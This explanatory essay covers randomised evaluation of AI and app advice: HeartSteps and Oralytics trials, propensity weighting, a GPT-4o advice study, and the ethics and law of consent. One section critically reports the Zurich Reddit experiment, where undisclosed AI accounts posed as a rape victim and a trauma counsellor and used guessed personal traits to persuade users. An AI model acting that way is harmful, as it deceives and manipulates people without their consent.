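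The cap does more harm than a small trial. If savings advice is two points worse for everyone, the cap causes about 200 extra missed payments per 100,000 users. Conferences accepted a similar loss because the cap also deterred fraud, but an operator with no second purpose can justify the loss only by the value of the evidence.

The cap has to apply to classes of advice, because an assistant could satisfy a cap on texts just by varying its wording. The operator should also rule out harmful advice before applying the cap, as conferences rule out reviewers with conflicts of interest. If only one acceptable class of advice remains for a user, the cap can't apply to that user.

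A cap doesn't guarantee that the log will cover any particular alternative. If the assistant can also recommend debt consolidation but always ranks it third, that advice will never appear under a 90% cap. Only a cap below 50% would force all three kinds of advice into the log, and the assistant would then have to withhold its preferred advice from more than half its users. Guaranteeing debt consolidation a 1% chance would cover it while withholding the preferred advice from far fewer users.

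## Health suggestions sent with a minimum probability in HeartSteps and Oralytics

HeartSteps and Oralytics are phone-based health programmes that encourage people to walk and to brush their teeth, respectively. Both repeatedly choose at random whether to send a person a short message, with a known probability that is guaranteed to stay at or above a minimum.

### The micro-randomised trial

A micro-randomised trial makes a new random assignment at every decision point, a moment when a message might help, instead of assigning each person to a treatment once as an ordinary trial does. The app checks whether the person is available. If so, it calculates and saves a probability of sending a message, then uses that probability to decide at random whether to send one. It records an outcome soon afterwards.

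*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a first trial, HeartSteps V1, which followed 37 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. The app could suggest a walk at five times a day, and did so with probability 0.30. The outcome was the number of steps the participant took in the 30 minutes after each decision point. The trial had 7,770 decision points, so it would have produced about 2,300 suggestions if everyone had always been available.

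The app sent no suggestions when people were unavailable. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* gives already walking as one reason, and Liao and colleagues give driving as another. The trial can't estimate the effect of a suggestion at these moments because the probability of sending one is zero by design, but no one needs that estimate.

For the N available decision points, the average effect of sending a suggestion is estimated by

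$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\frac{a_j r_j}{p_j}-\frac{(1-a_j)\,r_j}{1-p_j}\right]$$

where a is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, r is the step count, and p is the saved probability of sending. Everyone can have the app, because the comparison is between moments. The later HeartSteps II trial had no separate control group, as its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, explains. The large number of decision points makes the estimate more precise, but 37 people are still a small sample of the public.

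### Suggestions that lose their effect

Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from V1 that suggestions had less effect on walking the longer someone had been in the study. An average over all 42 days therefore overstates a suggestion's effect by the end of the study.

They also found that a suggestion appeared to have less effect when the person had recently received many others. They tracked recent suggestions with a running total called the dosage, which shrinks by 5% at each decision point and rises by 1 after a suggestion, so a suggestion's contribution halves in just under three days. V1 used the same probability throughout, so chance largely determined who had a high dosage. This makes the finding better evidence of fatigue than the decline over time, which could also reflect lost novelty or a change in the weather.

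Fatigue also limits what researchers can learn from the trial about other policies. The estimate above is the effect of one more suggestion on people who receive them 30% of the time. Under a policy of always sending, that suggestion would follow many more earlier ones. Even if everyone had always been available, five suggestions would have been sent in one day on only about four of the trial's 1,554 person-days by chance.

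### How a learning algorithm stops exploring

The next version, HeartSteps V2, was a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. It replaced the fixed probability with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the current probability that it is the best one. The algorithm keeps a normal distribution for the effect of a suggestion, updates it every night, and calculates the chance that the effect exceeds the estimated harm from future fatigue.

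As data accumulate, this distribution narrows and the probability moves towards zero or one. Suppose the estimated effect, after subtracting the cost, is a loss of 10 steps. The app would send a suggestion 16% of the time if the standard deviation were 10 steps, but only 0.04% of the time if it were 3. In the second case, the app would collect almost no further evidence about suggestions, so it couldn't detect that they had become useful again.

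Liao and colleagues kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8 so that analysts could evaluate other policies after the trial and the algorithm would keep learning as people changed. They criticise earlier health apps that chose messages without randomness or stopped exploring partway through. One weight-loss study, for example, explored at 10 decision points and then used the option estimated to be best at the remaining 14.

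The designers of Oralytics also limited its probabilities to make later analysis easier. In simulations, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Design | Probability of sending | Largest weight if sent | Largest weight if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| HeartSteps V2 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 10 | 5 |
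| Oralytics simulations | 0.10 to 0.90 | 10 | 10 |

### What the limits do to the weights

Suppose a person walks 100 steps in the half hour after a morning decision point and 300 after an evening one, and a suggestion adds 20 steps at either time. The algorithm has shifted towards sending suggestions in the evening, so it sends one with probability 0.1, the lower limit, in the morning and 0.8, the upper limit, in the evening.

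Out of 1,000 mornings and 1,000 evenings, 900 decision points have a suggestion, mostly in the evening. People take an average of 298 steps after a suggestion and 136 without one, but this difference of 161 steps is mostly the difference between evening and morning. Weighting corrects for this by giving morning suggestions a weight of 10 and evening ones 1.25, which makes the average after a suggestion 220 steps. The same calculation without a suggestion gives 200, so the estimated effect is the correct 20 steps.

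Without limits, the probabilities might have reached 0.001 and 0.999. The log would then contain about one morning with a suggestion and one evening without, each with a weight of 1,000. With weights self-normalised within each time of day, and a standard deviation of 200 steps at a given time of day, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 140 steps, compared with 13 under the limits.

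These caps apply to one decision at a time. Weights still multiply over a series of decisions, as they did over a hospital stay, so the caps help much more with questions about single suggestions than with questions about long sequences.

Known probabilities also protect the algorithm's own estimates. HeartSteps V2 fits a model of the form

$$r=\text{baseline}(x)+(a-p)\,\text{effect}(x)+\text{noise}$$

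The term a − p averages zero in every context, so a poor model of how much people walk without a suggestion doesn't bias the estimated effect, provided the model of the effect is right. In the example, the algorithm could ignore the time of day in its baseline and still estimate an effect of 20 steps.

### The cost to HeartSteps users

With five decision points a day for 90 days, someone who never benefits from suggestions would still receive about 45 of them because of the lower limit. The upper limit would withhold about 90 suggestions from someone who always benefits. If each withheld suggestion would have added 50 steps, that person would lose 4,500 steps in total, or 50 a day.

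*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that intervening too often in HeartSteps can burden people and lead them to disengage, so exploration can drive away users the programme needs to learn from.

Liao and colleagues examined eight early V2 participants. Seven walked more after decision points than they had in the week before they got the app, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. This gain compares two periods, so it could include the effects of the season or other parts of the app. The eighth participant walked less, and the estimated effect of a suggestion on this person fell below zero. The app still sent suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, which Liao and colleagues considered too high.

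That happened because the algorithm's estimate of the effect was still uncertain, and Thompson sampling explores more in that case. The lower limit wasn't responsible, since it would have allowed a probability of 0.1. Another participant responded well at first but began to respond less around July 10, and the app didn't start reducing the probability until about July 16. Liao and colleagues planned to revise the algorithm in response to both cases.

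### Oralytics

Oralytics gives people an electric toothbrush with sensors and can send a prompt before their usual morning and evening brushing times. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that enrolled 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient took part for 70 days and had 140 decision points. A storage error made seven patients' data unusable.

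The outcome is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm's reward also includes a penalty for burdening people with prompts. The algorithm learned from everyone's pooled data and updated once a week. Pooling helps when each person provides few records, but one patient's brushing then affects the probability that another gets a prompt. Analysts therefore can't treat the patients as independent when they calculate standard errors, even though they know every probability.

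The phone received new instructions only when the patient opened the app. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the system therefore drew up a schedule every night for the next 70 days. The schedule used the latest information for the first day and partly outdated information for the rest of the first two weeks. For the remaining days, it set the probability of sending a prompt to 0.5. If a patient hadn't opened the app for a week, the correct propensity for that day's prompt is the one in the schedule the phone received a week earlier.

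The service failed for 23 patients on two days in November and for 24 on two days in January, but their phones kept using the schedules they already had. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it used a probability of 0.5 throughout. A simpler backup, such as sending nothing during a failure, would have left those periods with no prompts to learn from.

Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from a prompt in that situation, then compared the results with the actual trial. They leave the effect of prompts on brushing across the whole trial to a separate analysis.

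The evidence that prompts were beneficial was convincing in the evening for patients who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. The algorithm also learned that prompts weren't worthwhile in the morning for engaged patients who already brushed for about 100 seconds. Those prompts may still have increased brushing, because the reward includes the burden penalty. In a third situation, the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts helped, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance.

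Each prompt is also one of several kinds of message. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* lists prizes, gifts to charity, feedback on brushing and educational facts. The app randomises whether to send a prompt, so the estimated effect of sending one is an average over the mix of messages the app uses. A new mix could have a different effect, as with a class of advice.

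### Advice given and advice followed

HeartSteps and Oralytics randomise whether to offer a suggestion. The person may not see it, or may see it and do nothing, so the trials estimate the effect of offering a suggestion, averaged over people who act on it and people who don't.

Keeping only the suggestions that people followed would repeat the mistake of comparing users by the option they chose. People probably follow walking suggestions when they have free time, and they might have walked more then anyway.

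Leaving out whole people is less harmful, because the app still randomised suggestions for those who remained. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* left out 10 of the 37 V1 participants because they had never interacted with the app, so its results apply only to people who use the app.

The analyst can estimate the effect of acting on advice with the same division used at a router's threshold. If randomly assigned savings advice raises the share of users who save by 20 percentage points and the share who miss no payments by two, dividing two by 20 gives an effect of ten percentage points for users who save because of the advice. As before, this assumes that the advice affects missed payments only by getting people to save. It also assumes that the advice doesn't lead anyone to save less.

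An operator choosing between two kinds of advice usually needs the two-point figure, because the operator controls what the assistant recommends but not what users do. That figure can change if a new version of the assistant is more or less persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when the system justified it badly. Two answers that both recommend savings could therefore have different effects if users follow one more often than the other.

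### A randomised study of chatbot advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people follow AI advice and the consequences of following it, in a trial run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the model received personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies.

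About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. In the personal-problem group, the share was above 60% even when the stakes were high.

Immediately after the conversations, people who received advice scored 0.09 lower on the study's combined well-being score than the control group, who talked about hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

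People who followed advice on personal problems improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But the gap was larger, at 0.17, in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that motivated people may both follow advice and improve for other reasons. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

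Dividing the difference in well-being by the difference in following rates wouldn't solve this, because the two groups followed advice about different things. The extra 16 percentage points therefore don't represent people who took up the same advice.

Personal information offers a better comparison, because everyone had discussed a personal problem. Giving it to the model raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. If the additional followers accounted for the whole improvement in well-being, each would have gained about 1.2, more than ten times the gap between followers and non-followers. Both estimates are imprecise, but it is more likely that personal information also improved the conversation or the advice itself.

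The model chose what to recommend and the researchers didn't randomise its choices, so the trial can't show whether someone with a difficult manager would do better to complain or to look for another job. Before participants saw the replies, an automated filter replaced any that it flagged as harmful, so the results describe the model with that filter.

### Where the comparison with open-ended advice fails

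HeartSteps and Oralytics choose whether to send a message. But someone who asks what to do with spare money needs an answer, and there may be many reasonable ones. Twelve kinds of advice can't each have a minimum probability of 0.1, because the probabilities would add up to at least 1.2.

Unwanted walking suggestions are easy to ignore, but advice about money can have lasting effects. A user who puts $1,000 into savings for six months instead of paying off a card that charges 20% interest pays about $100 in extra interest. The assistant can change its advice the next day, but the user may have already acted on it.

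Oralytics' designers could also assume that prompts do no immediate harm. In a pilot with nine people, the estimated effect of a prompt in the model's reference situation was −57 seconds of brushing on average. The designers treated this as noise and set the starting estimate of the effect to zero, because they saw no way for a prompt to make immediate brushing worse. That is reasonable for a toothbrushing reminder and a small pilot, but designers of a system that gives savings advice could not assume the same.

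Quick outcomes also matter. HeartSteps counts steps within half an hour and can adjust its policy that night, but a debt assistant would wait months for an outcome and couldn't attribute it to a single answer.

Some parts of a debt assistant resemble these apps. For example, it could decide at random each month whether to remind a user that a card payment is due, then record whether the payment arrived on time. With 10,000 users, it would make 60,000 such decisions in six months. If the reminder probability is 0.5 and 97% of payments arrive on time, the standard error of the reminder's estimated effect would be about 0.14 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 0.4 points. These data would provide no evidence about whether the user should pay off the card or save.

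## Harm and consent when advice is varied on real people

People in the HeartSteps and Oralytics trials had enrolled in a study, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users who had not enrolled. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to replies that change their minds. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-written comments.

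### The Zurich experiment

The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, a language model ranked them in a knockout tournament, and an account that looked human posted the winner. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

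That check let through comments by an AI posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, which the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), list in *META*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and report that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

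The university's ethics committee had seen a version of the plan in an application that Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* dates to April 2024. The application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't legally binding, and the researchers didn't follow all of it. The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it first.

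The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended. Before telling the forum on April 26, the moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The committee replied that it had no power to do so, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and, as Research Live reports, permanently stopped using the data.

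The researchers had argued that secrecy was necessary. In replies quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they said that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't suspect persuasion, as when a real manipulator approaches them. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum. OpenAI's approach avoided harm to the forum's users, but it measured something else, because a downloaded copy, like any log, doesn't record how posters would have reacted to replies that nobody posted.

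One of the moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they gladly help researchers who ask first, though they would have refused this study. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, pointed to a harm that individual consent forms don't cover. If members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people, the forum may stop working for everyone, including those who never received an AI reply.

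### What the experiment could have shown

| Source of replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers emphasised the gap between AI and human replies, but they hadn't randomised that comparison. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, and most don't write 16 drafts of a reply. The researchers did randomise personalisation, which was among the most intrusive parts of the study, and it made no detectable difference. If the three groups were about the same size, its estimated benefit was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

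The draft also analyzes only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted. Posters could delete a post after reading the AI's reply, so the remaining posts may not be typical. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the overall AI success rate from about 15% to under 7%.

The tournament had the same defect as a near-deterministic advisor. The system always posted the draft its judge graded highest, so no user saw the other 15. The experiment couldn't show whether the highest-graded drafts were more persuasive than the rejected ones. Posting a randomly chosen draft some of the time would have tested this without deceiving anyone further.

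### Facebook's news feed experiment

Facebook had provoked a similar dispute with a far milder change. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe how the company hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of the three had worked, decided its review board didn't need to examine the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had used only the results. The posts were real and Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed by formula, but users didn't know the company was trying to change their mood and couldn't opt out. The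 Zurich experiment raised the same objections, along with new ones about its use of invented people and personal profiles.

### The case against random advice and the case for it

Telling users that an assistant is an AI avoids the worst of the Reddit deception, but users can still be misled. Someone who asks what to do with spare money will normally take the answer as a judgement about their own finances. If the answer was drawn at random, that belief is false, and the user has no way to notice. People also act on such answers. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. A user who follows bad debt advice may pay extra interest, miss a payment and have a worse credit record for years.

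The random sampling in a language model's ordinary answers does little to justify varying advice on purpose. Sampling usually changes the wording rather than the advice, and an operator who relies on it isn't knowingly giving anyone advice they think is worse.

Giving everyone the same answer is also an intervention. If savings advice would raise the success rate by two percentage points, an assistant that always recommends the card causes 2,000 extra missed payments for every 100,000 users, and its operator never finds out. A uniform policy may give all users the worse answer indefinitely, whereas a trial would give it to only some of them.

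This argument is strongest when the operator is about to release untested advice, since the choice is then between exposing some users to it and exposing all of them. It is weaker when the existing advice has a record. The operator knows that 78% of users who hear card advice miss no payment, so those users face a known risk. It doesn't know whether savings advice would do better, but that alone doesn't entitle it to find out by putting a particular user at risk. Whether it may do so depends largely on whether that user would have agreed.

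### Do people object to experiments or to what they contain?

Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, studied how people judge such trials. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on every doctor's badge, others that he or she hangs it on the wall of every room, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one arrangement or the other. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often considered the experiment inappropriate even though they accepted either policy for everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this pattern the "A/B illusion".

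The averages alone don't prove that people dislike experiments. If 20% of people object to badges and a different 20% object to posters, 40% have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both, even if nobody minds randomisation. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn argued for an explanation of this kind in 2020, when they found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst condition in them. Heck and colleagues answered the same year with five studies in which each participant judged both policies and the experiment. Many participants disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies.

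Mazar and colleagues later ran one direct replication and six studies with altered scenarios, and concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute this in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointing out that the direct replication reproduced the original result. The other six studies changed several things at once, for example by asking participants to rate hospitals on six measures instead of one.

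The aversion therefore seems real in the original scenarios, but it is uncertain how far it extends to others. An operator should expect some users to object to a trial of two answers even when both are acceptable. Such objections are a reason to ask users first, but they don't show that the trial harms anyone. The Reddit users' anger isn't good evidence of this aversion, because few people would find it acceptable to invent a rape survivor even if it were done to every user.

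### Equipoise and the grader's score

Medical ethics allows a doctor to leave a patient's treatment to chance when there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that an individual doctor may still have a preference, provided that competent colleagues disagree. No patient then receives a treatment that the profession as a whole considers inferior.

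In debt advice, equipoise depends on the user. Advisers could reasonably disagree about whether someone with no savings and debt at 12% interest should save first, because a small reserve might prevent a missed payment. They would probably agree that someone with six months' wages in the bank and credit card debt at 25% should pay off the card.

A high grader score can leave experts uncertain about which advice is better. Suppose experts' views of the advantage of savings advice are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The grader's estimate is ten points, with an error standard deviation of ten points. Combining the two gives an expected advantage of 0.8 points and a 61% chance that savings advice is better. The experts should still be uncertain, so a trial is justified.

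If the grader's errors had a standard deviation of only two points, the expected advantage would be almost seven points, and savings advice would almost certainly be better. Continuing to give half the users card advice would then be hard to defend. But the operator can't know the grader is that accurate without first running most of the trial.

An untested score also can't create equipoise where experts agree. If every adviser would tell a user to pay off the card, a high score for savings is a reason to show the answer to the advisers, who may find an argument they had missed or an error in the grader. It isn't a sufficient reason to give that user savings advice at random. But experts can be confidently wrong. Right heart catheterisation was common in intensive care when Connors and colleagues found that patients who had it survived for a shorter time. A strict equipoise rule would prevent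 a trial from correcting such a mistake until other evidence had weakened the consensus.

### Consent law in late 2026

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A review board may waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study wouldn't be practicable without the waiver. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover a company that uses its own money to improve its own assistant, though consumer law still forbids the company from deceiving customers. Separate federal rules cover trials of medical products, and some states, such as Maryland, have broader rules.

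Randomisation doesn't by itself bring a test under the rules for research. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement instead. Even a university study can proceed without consent if a company deals with the participants. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's advertising system to test vaccination messages in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin exempted the study, and the researchers sought no consent, because they saw only totals. Seeing only totals protects privacy, but it doesn't affect whether a message could harm the person who reads it.

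Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act set consent rules for testing certain high-risk systems on real people before release. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, with a limited exception for law enforcement. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A test may last up to six months, with an extension of up to six more. Systems that assess creditworthiness are generally high-risk, but the rules don't cover an ordinary debt-advice assistant, which isn't on the high-risk list, or any system already on the market.

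*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules on real-world testing are in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay doesn't obviously suspend them. The Act also prohibits deliberately manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk. That prohibition could apply to a system built like the Zurich one, but it probably wouldn't cover two honest, competent answers about debt. So in both jurisdictions, an operator could probably randomise ordinary debt advice without asking anyone, subject to consumer and data-protection law, and its users would be protected mostly by safeguards it adopts voluntarily.

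### Randomising only among answers that reviewers accept

Financial advisers could read the candidate answers and decide which are acceptable for each kind of user before the system draws one. They need to be independent of the research team and to check that answers are truthful as well as inoffensive, because the Zurich study's reviewers were members of its research team and approved the false identities.

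The reviewers create a structural violation of positivity wherever they accept only one answer. Suppose they reject savings advice for the 20% of users with the highest interest rates, and in a trial among the other 80%, 82% of those who hear savings advice miss no payment. If every user heard savings advice ("always say B"), the worst-case bounds on the share who miss no payment would be 0.656 and 0.856, however large the trial.

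The operator can still estimate the value of recommending savings to the approved users and the card to everyone else, which is enough for many decisions. If card advice works for 78% of the excluded group, this policy's value is 0.812.

The users excluded from the trial are the ones a mistake would harm most. If the card advice they all receive is wrong, the trial won't reveal it. HeartSteps could leave out people who were driving without losing useful information, but a debt-advice operator needs to know what to tell people with expensive debt. The operator could randomise something safer for them, such as whether the assistant offers a call with a human adviser, and rely on bounds or natural experiments to evaluate the recommendation itself.

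### Asking for volunteers

An opt-in panel contains only users who have agreed that some of their advice may be chosen at random. Large studies of AI persuasion show that this is practical. All the participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave informed consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to the study but weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Users on a debt-advice panel could likewise agree to receive one of two reviewed answers without being told which one the system had drawn.

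If 5% of users agree to have their advice varied, detecting a two-point difference near an 80% success rate takes about 12,500 volunteers, and so about 250,000 invitations. A larger problem is that volunteers may differ from everyone else. Suppose savings advice raises volunteers' success rate by four percentage points, because they follow it carefully, and other users' by one. The average benefit for all users is 1.15 points, but the estimate from volunteers would be four, however many took part.

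Weighting can correct for recorded differences between volunteers and all users. If a quarter of all users have no savings but only 5% of volunteers do, each volunteer without savings gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.8. The effective sample size falls to 54% of the panel, so the operator needs 1.8 times as many people for the same precision. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded motivation or represent a group whose members never volunteer. The absence of such a group is also a positivity violation, but in who joins the panel rather than in what the assistant says.

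### Disclosure and debriefing

An operator could instead tell every user that the assistant sometimes varies its advice to learn what works, and let them opt out. This keeps more people in the trial, but many won't notice the disclosure, and one that most readers overlook doesn't secure informed consent. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of those who read a nutrition text with an AI label reported that it had mentioned a source.

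A notice that users do read can change the result. In the earlier example, savings advice led an extra 20% of users to save and raised the success rate by two points. If users trusted the advice less after learning that it might be random, and only an extra 15% saved, the effect would shrink to 1.5 points. The trial would then need 1.8 times as many users, and it would measure the effect of advice given with a warning. The Zurich researchers objected to consent for this reason. The objection matters less if the operator will keep the notice permanently, because the trial then measures the service people will use.

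People may also consent to a study without being told its most important feature. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot was instructed to push people's moral ratings in a chosen direction without saying so. Researchers who have to withhold something can explain it afterwards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, didn't hide that they were talking to an AI, and corrected the false claims before anyone in the affected groups left. Debriefing people after the outcome is measured reduces precision only slightly. But for debt advice, the outcome is measured six months later, when a correction can no longer undo a missed payment.

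### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends the trial, or one part of it, once the results show harm. But if the operator tests the difference five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A stricter threshold for each test brings that chance back to 5%, but the trial may then need up to 23% more users. Rules that are very strict at first and relax later need only about 3% more, though they react to early harm more slowly.

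Delayed outcomes weaken every such rule. The operator could watch payments in the first month instead, but savings advice might look good then, because users have cash in hand, and harm them later as interest accumulates. Enrolling people in small batches is safer, though a trial with several batches could take years.

Stopping also reduces overlap. If the operator ends savings advice for renters after a bad early result, the propensity for giving renters that advice is zero from then on. Some of the groups dropped this way will have had bad early results by chance, and there will be no later records to correct their low estimates.

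### Follow-up and redress

To compensate users, the operator has to find out what happened to them. Suppose it loses contact with 10% of the people in each group. Without assumptions about the missing users, the success rate in each group is uncertain by 10 points and the difference between the groups by 20, which would be too uncertain to detect a two-point effect. Bank records could supply most of the missing outcomes, but each user would have to agree to share them.

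Compensating users can change the outcome being measured. Refunding the $100 of extra interest from the earlier example to 5,000 users would cost about $500,000. If the operator pays during the trial, the money may prevent some of the missed payments the trial is meant to measure. If the operator waits, someone may miss a payment they could have made with the $100. The operator could help anyone in difficulty immediately and, in both groups, count each person helped as having missed a payment. This keeps the comparison fair, but the outcome then includes people who needed help as well as those who missed a payment. A promise of compensation may also make users more willing to follow the advice, so the operator should make the same promise to both groups.
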